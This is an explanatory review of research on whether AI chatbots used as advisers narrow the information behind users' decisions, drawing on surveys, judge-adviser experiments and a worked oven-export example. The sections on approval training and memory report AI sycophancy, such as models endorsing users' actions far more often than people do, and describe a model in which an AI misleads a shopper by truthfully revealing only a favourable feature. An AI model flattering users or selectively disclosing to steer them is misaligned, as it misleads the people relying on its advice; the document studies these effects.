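# Do trusted AI advisers narrow the information behind their users' decisions?

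## What is informational diversity, and how could an adviser reduce it?

Informational diversity is the number and independence of the facts, arguments and viewpoints that bear on a decision. Independence matters as much as number, because ten newspaper articles that repeat one press release add little to it, whereas two people who have looked at a problem separately may each know something the other missed. People who rely on advice can usually catch one adviser's mistake only if another adviser doesn't share it. This applies to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as to human advisers, because many people now ask chatbots questions they once asked other people.

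A manager at a firm that makes commercial ovens has to decide whether to start selling in Poland. Suppose first that she asks three people. Her sales director thinks demand is strong, because two Polish bakery chains have already enquired. The firm's accountant worked on an expansion into Austria that lost money, and worries about the cost of a repair network. A friend who runs a wholesale business in Kraków tells her that bakeries there usually lease their ovens, which nobody at the firm knew. The three disagree for largely unrelated reasons.

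Now suppose she describes the plan to a chatbot instead. Within a minute she has a page on market size, competitors, product rules, currency risk and repair costs. It covers more topics than the three conversations did, and it may well be better on product rules than anyone she knows. But it is based on one system's training and searches, and on what she typed. The chatbot can't take the Austrian failure into account unless she mentions it. The leasing habit will appear only if somebody wrote it down where the system could find it. If the estimate of market size is wrong, she has no other estimate to compare it with.

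A trusted adviser is a source whose advice the decision-maker regularly seeks and acts on without checking most of it, so one such exchange doesn't make the chatbot a trusted adviser. But there are reasons to expect the habit to form. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) presents an economic model in which a chief executive can take a problem to the board or to an AI. Going to the board is risky because directors may see a request for help as a sign of low ability and replace the executive. Asking the AI is private and costs almost nothing. The more problems the AI can solve by itself, the less often the executive in the model turns to the board. The model is theoretical and doesn't show how often real executives skip their directors, but the oven-maker's manager has a similar incentive because she can ask a chatbot without showing her sales director that she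 is unsure.

### Three levels of diversity

People who worry that AI "narrows" thinking can mean different things. They may mean the information behind a single decision, such as how many separate sources and arguments the manager weighed before she chose Poland. They may mean one person's choices over time, since a manager who takes every expansion decision to the same adviser could end up always picking large neighbouring markets, even if she had good arguments for each. Or they may mean the differences between people, such as whether the managers of twenty competing firms still make different choices when they face similar questions.

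The range of arguments each person hears can grow while the range across the group shrinks. Suppose twenty managers each hear six arguments from colleagues, and the group as a whole hears sixty different ones. Then all twenty switch to the same chatbot, which gives them all the same ten arguments. Each manager now hears more arguments than before, but the total across the group has fallen from sixty to ten. The managers may be right to feel better informed, but their choices may still converge.

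A chatbot can also make each manager's own choices more uniform over the years while increasing the differences between managers. This happens if it adapts to each manager's record, so that a cautious manager gets cautious advice every time and a bold one gets bold advice.

Diversity is also distinct from quality. Smith Business Insight's *Do Chatbots Expand or Narrow Leaders’ Perspectives?*, an interview with a business-school programme director, mentions research in which ChatGPT improved the quality of individual ideas but tended to reduce their diversity. Someone who looked only at her own improved idea would not notice the reduction in diversity.

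Some of the narrowing can start when users choose an adviser. People tend to associate with and trust others who are similar to themselves, a tendency called homophily that sociologists have found in more than a hundred studies of social networks. If this extends to AI, users will favour assistants whose manner and opinions resemble their own.

The advice can also lean towards the user's own view after the choice is made. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Personalisation means adapting an AI's answers to what it knows about the user. Personalisation needn't be harmful (the manager would want an answer that took account of Austria), but either one can lead the AI to repeat her own view, which she may then count as a second opinion.

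Model monoculture is a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same AI model or on models that behave alike. It can shrink the differences between people even when the models don't slant their advice and every answer is honest and sensible.

### How far advice moves people

Psychologists measure the influence of advice with a simple design, the judge-adviser experiment. A participant (the "judge") makes a first estimate of some quantity, say the yearly sales of commercial ovens in Poland. The participant then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

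weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a manager first estimates 20 million euros, receives advice of 50 million and settles on 29 million, she has moved 9 million of the 30 million between her estimate and the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, so it can't capture advice that only makes someone surer of what they already thought.

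*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) is a theoretical paper about human advisers whose clients also consult an AI. Summarising earlier experiments, it notes that people often revise their first judgement only part of the way towards the advice they receive. How far they move depends on what they already know, how uncertain they are, how expert the adviser seems and how much is at stake.

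A higher weight of advice also brings people who share an adviser closer together, whether or not the advice is good. Suppose two managers start at 20 and 60 million euros, and the same chatbot gives both a figure of 50 million. If each gives the advice a weight of 0.3, they finish at 29 and 57 million, and the gap between them falls from 40 to 28 million. With a weight of 0.8, they finish at 44 and 52 million, 8 million apart. When everyone receives the same advice and gives it the same weight w, the gaps between people shrink to 1 − w of their original size.

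The experimenter decides which advice arrives, however. A weight of advice reveals nothing about the friend in Kraków whom the manager never phoned.

### The effective number of advisers

The number of advisers can be a misleading guide to informational diversity, because advisers with the same training or sources tend to make the same errors. Statisticians can measure how correlated those errors are.

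Suppose that n advisers each estimate the same quantity, and each estimate equals the true value plus an error. The advisers are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero over many questions. They are also equally accurate, meaning that each error has the same variance s² (the average squared error). Any two advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ. If ρ = 0, one adviser's error doesn't help predict another's, and if ρ = 1, all the advisers make the same error. When ρ is above zero, the advisers have correlated errors, which means they tend to err on the same questions and in the same direction.

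The decision-maker takes the plain average of the n estimates. To find the variance of the average error, start with the sum of the errors. Its variance consists of n individual variances, each equal to s², plus a covariance of ρs² for every ordered pair of different advisers, of which there are n(n − 1). Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n²:

error variance = [ns² + n(n − 1)ρs²] / n² = s²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

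If the advisers are fully independent, ρ is zero and this reduces to s²/n, so three advisers cut the variance to a third. The effective number of advisers is the number of fully independent advisers whose average would be as accurate as that of the correlated advisers actually consulted. Setting s² divided by that number equal to the expression above gives:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

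Three advisers at ρ = 0.2 are equivalent to 3/1.4, or about 2.1, independent advisers. At ρ = 0.8 they are equivalent to 3/2.6, or about 1.15, so the second and third together add about 15% of one independent adviser. If each adviser's estimate of the Polish market has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 million euros, the average of three independent estimates has a typical error of 5.8 million. At ρ = 0.2 the typical error is 6.8 million, and at ρ = 0.8 it is 9.3 million, which is hardly better than asking one person.

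For any positive correlation ρ, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many advisers the decision-maker consults. This is because the denominator can also be written as nρ + (1 − ρ), which is larger than nρ whenever ρ is below 1.

| Advisers consulted | Effective number at ρ = 0 | At ρ = 0.2 | At ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.22 |
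| No limit | No limit | 5 | 1.25 |

Two colleagues whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth about 1.7 independent advisers. That is more than any number of equally accurate chatbots whose errors correlate at 0.8. (Both correlations are illustrations here, not measurements.)

That comparison depends heavily on the advisers being equally accurate. A single chatbot would be as accurate as the average of three human advisers at ρ = 0.2 if its typical error were about a third smaller than a single human adviser's, since its error variance would then be about 1.4/3 as large. The comparison also assumes that advisers are unbiased. If every adviser overestimates the Polish market by 5 million euros on average, combining their estimates does not remove that bias.

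The formula also concerns averages of numbers. The classic result for yes-or-no votes is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is more often right than wrong, their majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) examines the theorem for groups of AI advisers.

### How many people ask AI for advice

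Surveys mostly ask whether people use AI and less often whether they act on its advice. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. In their report, *Americans and AI 2026*, 49% said they used chatbots, and about a quarter used one daily. Of all adults, 42% used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support or advice, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) cites research by the polling firm Ipsos in which nearly one in five people in Britain turned to AI for personal advice.

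Records of actual conversations don't rely on users' memories, though they come from the companies that sell the chatbots. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified about 1.1 million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. They labelled 49% of the messages "Asking", which means seeking information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions. By late June 2025 the share was 51.6%. Among work messages it was 35%. The category also includes factual questions, such as who followed Lincoln as president, so the share of messages seeking advice must be lower.

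Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a much stricter definition, counting only conversations in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. About 6% of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, qualified in March and April 2026. Of these, 27% were about health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. In 22%, people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The rest may have done so without mentioning it, and Anthropic could not tell whom any of these people would have asked without Claude.

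Many executives use AI, but most use it little. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In a typical working week, 28% used no AI and 7% used it for more than five hours, with an average of 1.5 hours. In Britain, the share of non-users fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year. The survey did not separate advice from other uses such as drafting text, so its figures are an upper bound on how many of these executives consult AI about decisions at work.

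Trust is harder to measure. Gottfried and colleagues put their question about accuracy to non-users, 45% of whom gave distrust of the information as a major reason for not using chatbots. Among users, 58% thought chatbots made them better informed and 10% thought chatbots made them less informed, but this isn't quite the same as trust. Behaviour may be a better guide. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, describes work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications, so people don't trust the advice blindly.

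Even so, some evidence suggests that having an answer available can make people feel they know enough. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which participants with access to AI advice largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered far more questions, got them right less often and became much more confident. People who feel they already know enough have little reason to ask anyone else.

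Many users have more than one assistant. In the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 24% used Google's Gemini, while 49% used any chatbot. If everyone who named a brand belongs to that 49%, at least 19% of adults must use both (44 + 24 − 49), or about four in ten chatbot users. This is a rough inference, because Pew asked everyone about the brands, including people who had just said they didn't use chatbots. Trade-press figures also suggest that many people use more than one. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 66% of respondents used ChatGPT to manage their finances and 54% used Gemini. However, another PYMNTS report (2026) found that mainly heavy users tried several platforms, while lighter users tended to consolidate.

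Someone with two assistants on their phone may not put the same question to both. If the manager did ask both about Poland, and their errors correlated at 0.8, the two together would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent advisers.

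## Do people prefer AI advisers that resemble them?

The oven-maker's manager can choose among several chatbots and tell any of them how to behave. If she favours the one that thinks as she does, she may lose other perspectives before she asks a question. Artificial similarity is the resemblance of an AI to its user, or to another AI, that comes from training, instructions or stored user data.

A chatbot can resemble its user in several ways. It may have given the same answers as the user to earlier questions, or tend to get the same questions wrong. It may take the user's side on a political issue. Its style may match the user's personality, or its arguments may appeal to values the user holds, such as loyalty or achievement. A chatbot can resemble its user in one of these ways but not another. For example, it could write as cautiously as the manager does and still recommend opening in Poland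 next month.

People can also like an adviser without following it. The manager, for example, might enjoy talking to a chatbot that never changes her mind. Researchers measure liking with ratings of trust, competence or closeness, and they measure following by what people do with the advice, such as how often they switch to the adviser's answer after it contradicts their own.

### Agreement on earlier answers

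In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues ran an early test of whether people defer more to an algorithm that tends to agree with them. They asked 493 people to predict whether particular defendants would be arrested again within three years. Participants made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and could then revise their own.

Ten of the first 15 cases were hard, meaning that people were unsure about them and two equally accurate prediction models gave opposite answers. The researchers chose which model's answer to display so that the algorithm matched the participant on nine, five or one of the ten. Some participants learned the true outcome after each case. Everyone then worked through 15 more cases without being told the outcomes, and the predictions for these all came from the same model.

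Earlier agreement barely affected how much people relied on the algorithm in these later cases. Among participants who had not seen outcomes, those whose algorithm had agreed with them on five hard cases switched to its answer 9 percentage points more often than those whose algorithm had agreed on one, a difference that could be due to chance. Agreement on nine cases produced no further clear increase. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may have considered the algorithm redundant if it nearly always agreed with them and unreliable if it nearly always disagreed. But participants were divided by level of agreement and by whether they saw outcomes, which left only about 80 people in each group, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

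Agreement made people more confident in their own predictions, but only if they had not seen outcomes. Going from one match to five raised confidence by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Going from five to nine added another 0.17, though that estimate is less certain. A weight-of-advice measure would not capture this effect.

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) found that people relied more on a model that agreed with them more often. Their 301 participants predicted whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Lu and Yin used a pilot study to pick 20 cases on which people felt sure of their answers and at least 80% gave the same answer. The model matched the majority answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, and participants weren't told whether it was right.

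Lu and Yin gave all three models the same accuracy, 70%, so that a model that agreed more would not also be more accurate. The majority was right on 14 of the 20 cases, so a model that always agreed with it scored 70%. Whenever they made a model disagree on a case that the majority had right, they also made it disagree on one that the majority had wrong.

Participants then faced ten cases on which people usually felt unsure, and every group received the same advice. The group that had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer more often than the group that had seen the least. The difference was 0.49 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. The difference in the share of final answers that matched the model's was smaller (d = 0.34). Reliance also rose on cases where the model was wrong, and participants rated the model that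 agreed with them as more accurate even though it wasn't.

In a second experiment, 466 participants also learned, before the final ten cases, that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of the earlier ones. This accuracy figure had a significant effect on how much they relied on the model, but their earlier agreement with it no longer did.

Using agreement as a clue to accuracy can be quite sensible. Suppose a user answers a share p of yes-or-no questions correctly, an adviser answers a share a correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

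agreement = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) = (1 − p) + a(2p − 1)

If the user is right 80% of the time, an adviser who is right 90% of the time will agree with her on 74% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%, so she can identify the better adviser by how often it agrees with her. But if she is right only half the time, every adviser will agree with her on half the questions, regardless of its accuracy. Fogliato and colleagues' participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases, so they could learn almost nothing about the algorithm's accuracy from its agreement with them on those cases. Lu and Yin used cases where people felt sure, and agreement is normally more informative in such cases.

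Agreement is a very poor clue to accuracy when the adviser's errors aren't independent of the user's. A perfect copy of the user would agree with her on every question but, like her, be right only 80% of the time. Judged by agreement, it would look better than the independent adviser who is right 90% of the time. Lu and Yin warn that people may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could correct them.

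### Making the same mistakes

Two AI advisers can be equally accurate but get different questions wrong. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested whether people care which questions an adviser gets wrong. They first asked 305 people to judge one of three things: whether a face belonged to someone over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted a second date. They used the answers to identify the cases people usually got wrong.

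They then built decision aids whose mistakes fell on the cases people found hardest, on the cases people found easiest, or at random. Within each task and accuracy level, the aids were equally accurate. Another 596 people used one aid each for 50 cases. After each of the first 25, they saw whether they and the aid had been right.

People rated the aid with human-like errors as more useful and more predictable than the one that failed on easy cases, by 0.4 and 0.6 points on five-point scales. They also estimated its accuracy to be about 6 percentage points higher, even though they had seen its results. When the aid contradicted them, they were more likely to defer to it if its errors were human-like. The rows below are calculated from the shares of first and final answers that the researchers report.

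| | Human-like errors | Random errors | Errors on easy cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid contradicted the person's first answer | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Person then switched to the aid's answer | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Share of all answers the aid changed this way | 11% | 14% | 15% |

Users were more likely to change their answer when the aid with human-like errors disagreed with them. But the aid that failed on easy cases disagreed more than twice as often, so it changed more answers overall (the third row is the product of the first two). Its users also ended up slightly more accurate, though this difference was only just statistically significant.

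Resemblance didn't help people tell good advice from bad, either. They accepted advice more readily from the aid that made human-like errors, whether the advice was correct or incorrect.

These aids were deliberately extreme, since they made mistakes on only one kind of case. Real systems probably differ less from their users, so the gaps between 43% and 26% and between 11% and 15% may be larger than people would experience with ordinary software.

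### Opinions and personality

The experiments above used algorithms that gave short predictions, but an AI that holds a conversation can also resemble its user in opinions and personality. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) tested both kinds of resemblance with 1,000 people in Britain in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. Participants first reported their opinions and completed a personality questionnaire. Each then spent three to five minutes discussing a subject, such as higher taxes on the rich or the value of space exploration, with a version of GPT-5. The researchers had instructed it to argue for or against and to behave as an extrovert or an introvert.

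People gave higher ratings to a chatbot that shared their opinion. A one-standard-deviation increase in opinion match went with ratings that were 0.22 standard deviations higher for trust, 0.19 for competence and 0.16 for satisfaction. A closer personality match went with slightly lower ratings on all three measures. Introverts rated the introverted chatbot lower than extroverts did, perhaps because two reserved partners struggle to keep a conversation going.

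Participants also thought the chatbot that agreed with them was more persuasive. Yet their answers moved more towards the chatbot's side after conversations in which it disagreed with them. Some of this pattern could arise without any persuasion, because people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again, and no comparison group answered twice without a conversation. But milder second answers can't easily explain the average shift towards the chatbot's side, which was about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, because the researchers assigned the sides at random.

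Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect for resemblance in personality in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*. In their three experiments, every participant chatted with two contrasting versions of GPT-4 and then rated how close they felt to each. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

The first experiment analyzed data from 89 people and compared an anxious-sounding version of the chatbot with a calm one. Participants preferred the calm version overall. However, more anxious people felt closer to the anxious version than less anxious people did, while closeness to the calm version didn't reliably depend on anxiety. The effect of matching was d = 0.57. The second experiment, with 97 people, compared an extroverted version with an introverted one, and the effect of matching was d = 0.44. Extroverts felt closer to the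 extroverted version than introverts did, but introverts felt no closer to the introverted version than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues had also found that introverts had no special fondness for an introverted chatbot.

The third experiment gave each of 100 people one chatbot that mirrored their personality profile and another with the opposite profile. People felt closer to the mirroring chatbot (d = 0.57), and 64% preferred it. The reason may be that the opposite of a typical person's profile is unpleasant, rather than homophily. For example, someone who describes herself as agreeable gets a disagreeable chatbot as her opposite. The mirroring chatbots did write more positive and fewer negative messages, and agreeable participants showed the preference most strongly. Comparing two equally pleasant chatbots would test homophily better.

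The closeness score needs caution because a person could score higher just by noticing the resemblance. It averaged ratings of six statements, including "I felt that we are similar" and, scored in reverse, "I felt that they were different from me". Other statements were about enjoying the conversation and being willing to chat again, which is closer to choosing an adviser, but no experiment involved asking people to take advice.

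This may explain part of the contrast with Eder and colleagues, who asked about trust and competence. Their participants also met only one chatbot each, so they couldn't compare it with one that had a different personality. *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves*, a post by the researchers who ran the GPT-4 experiments, proposes that mirroring a person's psychology could increase trust and the sense of being cared for, perhaps even in healthcare. The conversational-AI company OneReach.ai supplied the chatbot platform through a fellowship. The researchers' data are better evidence for a sense of connection than for trust in advice.

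### Sharing a decision or sharing the reasons

An adviser can also resemble its user in its values. Eder and colleagues cite work by Mehrotra and colleagues in which people trusted an artificial agent more when its values were similar to their own. But people can share values and still reach different decisions, or reach the same decision for different reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*.

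The researchers recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain, who completed a standard questionnaire about their values. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other. For example, choosing between a close friend's birthday party and staying at home to prepare a work presentation set care for others against achievement. The researchers assumed that a participant's values favoured the option associated with whichever of the two values scored higher on their questionnaire.

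Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For someone who put care above achievement, the replies to the party dilemma were roughly as follows:

- The adviser that shared both decision and reasons recommended the party, because being there shows care for the friend.
- The adviser that shared only the decision also recommended the party, but because turning up would show competence and strengthen one's reputation.
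- The adviser that shared only the reasons recommended staying at home, because caring for a friend over the long run means not overextending oneself.

Each adviser kept its role through all eight dilemmas, and participants chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision of their own. 40% chose the adviser that shared only their reasons, 31% chose the one that shared both their reasons and their decision, and 29% chose the one that shared only their decision. The first adviser's lead of 8 to 10 percentage points over the other two was statistically reliable.

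Park and colleagues suggest that people may value hearing an alternative argued from what they already care about, much as they can find a devil's advocate useful. If so, people could prefer similar advisers and still get opposing advice. The manager could welcome the case against Poland from a chatbot that shared her concern for the firm's employees.

These numbers could also arise if participants simply picked an adviser that recommended what they already wanted to do. The researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire and never asked which option the person preferred. If the questionnaire identified that option correctly 60% of the time, the two advisers recommending the inferred option would share 60% of the choices, or about 30% each, and the only adviser recommending the other option would receive 40%, which is very close to the observed result.

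Park and colleagues acknowledge that measured values may not match the decisions people would make, and that they can't tell whether participants were looking for alternatives. Asking people to decide before they saw the advisers would have helped. A fourth adviser that shared neither the participants' decision nor their reasons would have shown whether people welcome disagreement only from advisers who share their values. So the experiment doesn't establish that people like AI advisers to contradict them.

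In the last part of the study, participants considered six new tasks, including answering an apology, giving to charity and screening job applicants. For each task, they chose one of the same advisers to consult and one to act on their behalf, or declined to use any. They also decided whether to let an adviser draft replies to friends, which they could edit before sending.

People refused more often when the AI would have more control. They rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% of choices about drafting and 38% of choices about letting the AI act. The fairest comparison is between consulting and acting, because both involved the same six tasks. People evidently need more than resemblance before they delegate a choice to an AI instead of asking its advice and choosing themselves. Even an adviser that matched both their decision and their reasons didn't clearly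 persuade them.

The earlier preference for the adviser that shared only the reasons also disappeared. Relative to that adviser, choices shifted by 13 percentage points towards the one that matched both, but no adviser had a reliable lead in these tasks. Greater control may have made people want closer agreement, or the change may have come from the procedure, since participants could no longer read each adviser's answer before choosing an adviser. All the choices were hypothetical, so the advisers' actions had no real consequences for participants.

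People with firmer values were more likely to refuse an AI adviser. The third of participants with the largest gaps between competing values on the questionnaire chose no adviser in 17% of their choices about consulting, compared with 5% for the third with the smallest gaps. For drafting, the figures were 41% and 16%. These exploratory comparisons suggest that matching an AI to someone's values may have the least effect on people who hold those values most firmly.

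### Why the results differ

Feedback explains some of the disagreement between studies. When people can't see whether an adviser is right, its agreement with their own answers is one of the few clues they have. Lu and Yin found that people stopped relying on this clue when they were given a single accuracy figure. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, agreement no longer affected confidence once people saw the outcomes.

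But participants in the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also received feedback, and they still favoured human-like errors. Their feedback showed which cases the aid got wrong as well as how many. An aid that fails on a question nearly everybody finds easy can look absurd, even if its total score is good. So feedback may stop people from judging an aid's accuracy by how often it agrees with them, but still leave them uncomfortable with unfamiliar mistakes.

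The kind of resemblance also matters. Shared opinions raised trust in a chatbot more consistently than a similar personality did, though a similar personality made people feel closer to it. An algorithm that only matched its user's predictions had little social character. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people might respond more to an algorithm if they knew its developer shared their values.

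People may have better reason to prefer a similar adviser on questions of values than on questions of fact. An adviser that shares the manager's optimism is no more likely to know how many ovens Polish bakeries will buy. But how much risk a family firm should take depends partly on values, so an adviser that shares hers may give her better advice about it. However, she may also rely on a chatbot she chose for its values to estimate the market.

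Much of the advice people seek from chatbots comes without quick feedback. The manager won't know for years whether Poland was a good idea, and she will never learn how the firm would have done in another country. The same is true for someone who asks whether to leave a partner. Lu and Yin found that agreement increased reliance in some conditions, while accuracy figures displaced its influence in others. Decisions like these are closer to the first set of conditions.

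Only Park and colleagues let people choose among advisers for later tasks, and those choices were hypothetical. In the other experiments the researchers assigned the AI, so participants couldn't abandon a less similar one for one they rated higher, as people can outside the laboratory. If the participants in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' study had tried both extreme aids and kept the one they rated as more useful, they would have kept the aid that changed 11% of their answers rather than the one that changed 15%.

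## Do AI advisers lean towards what their users already believe?

Suppose the oven-maker's IT department picks the chatbot, so the manager can't choose one whose answers match her views. The answers may still lean towards her view. Developers may have trained the chatbot to give answers that people approve of, her question may contain her opinion, and the chatbot may have stored her earlier opinions.

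### Training on approval

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. In the usual method, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

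A chatbot can learn to flatter its users without anyone asking for flattery. If raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the reward model will tend to score agreement slightly higher, and training on those scores will make the chatbot more agreeable.

An AI trained this way could mislead its user without stating anything false. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives the example of a shopper choosing between two products, A and B. B has two features, each of which may be good or bad, and the AI can truthfully reveal only one. Its reward is the benefit the shopper expects from the advice when she receives it. Good news about B makes her switch from A to B, and the AI's reward is 1/2. Bad news leaves her with A, and the reward is zero. So when B has one good feature and one bad one, the AI reveals the good one, and the shopper buys B although A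 would have suited her better.

Real chatbots agree with their users a lot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in all of these cases, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

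The Reddit figure may overstate sycophancy. The researchers picked only posts where readers had blamed the poster, so any time a model misjudged who was at fault, it counted as siding with the user. Giving the models the other person's account of the same conflicts would help separate sycophancy from poor judgement.

These figures don't show that approval training is the cause, either. But Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic answers about 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, and approval training would teach models to follow that preference. They argue that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more appeasing.

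People don't seem to want unlimited agreement, though. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) instructed a chatbot to support participants' leanings more than usual, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. Both this result and the ratings that Cheng and colleagues collected would make sense if people prefer some agreement to disapproval but dislike too much flattery. In that case, training chatbots on users' approval might make them moderately sycophantic without making them more so every year.

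### Questions that carry an assumption

The manager might type "Why is Poland a good market for commercial ovens?" and get a list of reasons. The chatbot needn't be sycophantic to do this, since she asked about only one side. If she asked what could go wrong there, the same chatbot would give her a different list.

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) examined this problem in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as nuclear energy and the health effects of caffeine, and then wrote a search term to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis judged between 9% and 34% of the terms to be slanted, depending on the topic. The slant tended to match what people already believed, but only weakly, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.24.

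The correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.34, when another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had written their search term to confirm what they believed, so people can ask one-sided questions without meaning to.

Leung and Urminsky then tested whether one-sided questions to a chatbot affect beliefs. They showed 774 people an answer that ChatGPT-3.5 had given to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Although the answers acknowledged the other side, the two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates ended up about half a standard deviation apart. Among other participants who had entered the same queries into Google, the gaps were 1.39 standard deviations for nuclear energy, 0.54 for gas prices and 0.29 for crime. The gaps were therefore not consistently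 larger or smaller with ChatGPT than with Google.

The researchers chose the queries in that test, so it doesn't show how much people's own wording keeps their beliefs in place. Another of the studies does, using Google rather than an AI adviser. Leung and Urminsky asked 751 people for their views on caffeine, then told half to search with their own terms and half to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people who used their own terms, a one-point difference in initial belief went with a difference of 0.64 points after the search, compared with 0.55 points among those who used the balanced term. The balanced term therefore made people's final views depend slightly less on their initial ones, but more than half of the original difference remained.

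A chatbot can also give a broader answer than the user's question requires. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask about age and mental ability, and gave some of them a chatbot instructed to cover several perspectives. These participants ended up with more positive beliefs about ageing than those whose chatbot gave the most relevant answer, and they found the replies just as useful.

Conversation itself may encourage slanted questions. For *Generative Echo Chamber?*, an early test of this, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 people to research a controversial topic, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a conversational system built on a language model. For each topic, all the systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. People still asked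 the conversational systems more biased questions. Perhaps conversation invites people to explain what they think instead of typing a few keywords.

In a second experiment with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues gave some participants a conversational system biased towards their existing view, and those participants' questions became even more biased. Psychologists call this preference for information that matches one's views selective exposure. The experiment suggests that biased answers can lead people to ask more biased questions. However, these systems are now old, and today's chatbots may lead people to form different habits.

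Users' wording can change the advice even when they don't state an opinion. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found that GPT-5.2 advised men and women to put different shares of their savings into equities. About two-thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts. The other third appeared when the researchers attached a gender label to otherwise identical prompts.

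### Memory and personalisation

A chatbot could have stored a detail like a gender label from earlier conversations. Chatbots with a memory typically save notes about the user or search past conversations, then give the model the relevant passages along with the new question. The model responds much as if the user had typed those passages.

If the manager wrote in March that she was keen on Poland, her enthusiasm could therefore influence an answer in June, even if her June question is neutral. If the June answer agrees with her, she may express the opinion more firmly next time, which gives the chatbot a stronger opinion to store. Memory can also weaken her enthusiasm, for example if the chatbot reminds her of the Austrian failure.

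United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a theoretical model in which a user has a hunch, the AI affirms it, and the user becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, which the AI affirms too. In the model, even a user who updates her beliefs perfectly rationally can become confident in something false. The model shows that this spiral is possible, but it can't measure how common it is.

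Personalisation can also affect whom people talk to. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *From Social Division to Cohesion with AI Message Suggestions*, had 557 people discuss divisive political topics in small online groups. After each three-minute round, participants could stay, join another group or start a new one. Some wrote all their own messages. Others received suggestions from GPT-4o, which either helped them express their own opinion or also took account of the opinions of the people they were talking to. The AI wrote 45% of the messages when it only helped people express their own opinion, and 37% when it also considered the opinions of others. Participants could ignore or edit its suggestions, but they left 96% of the ones they sent unchanged.

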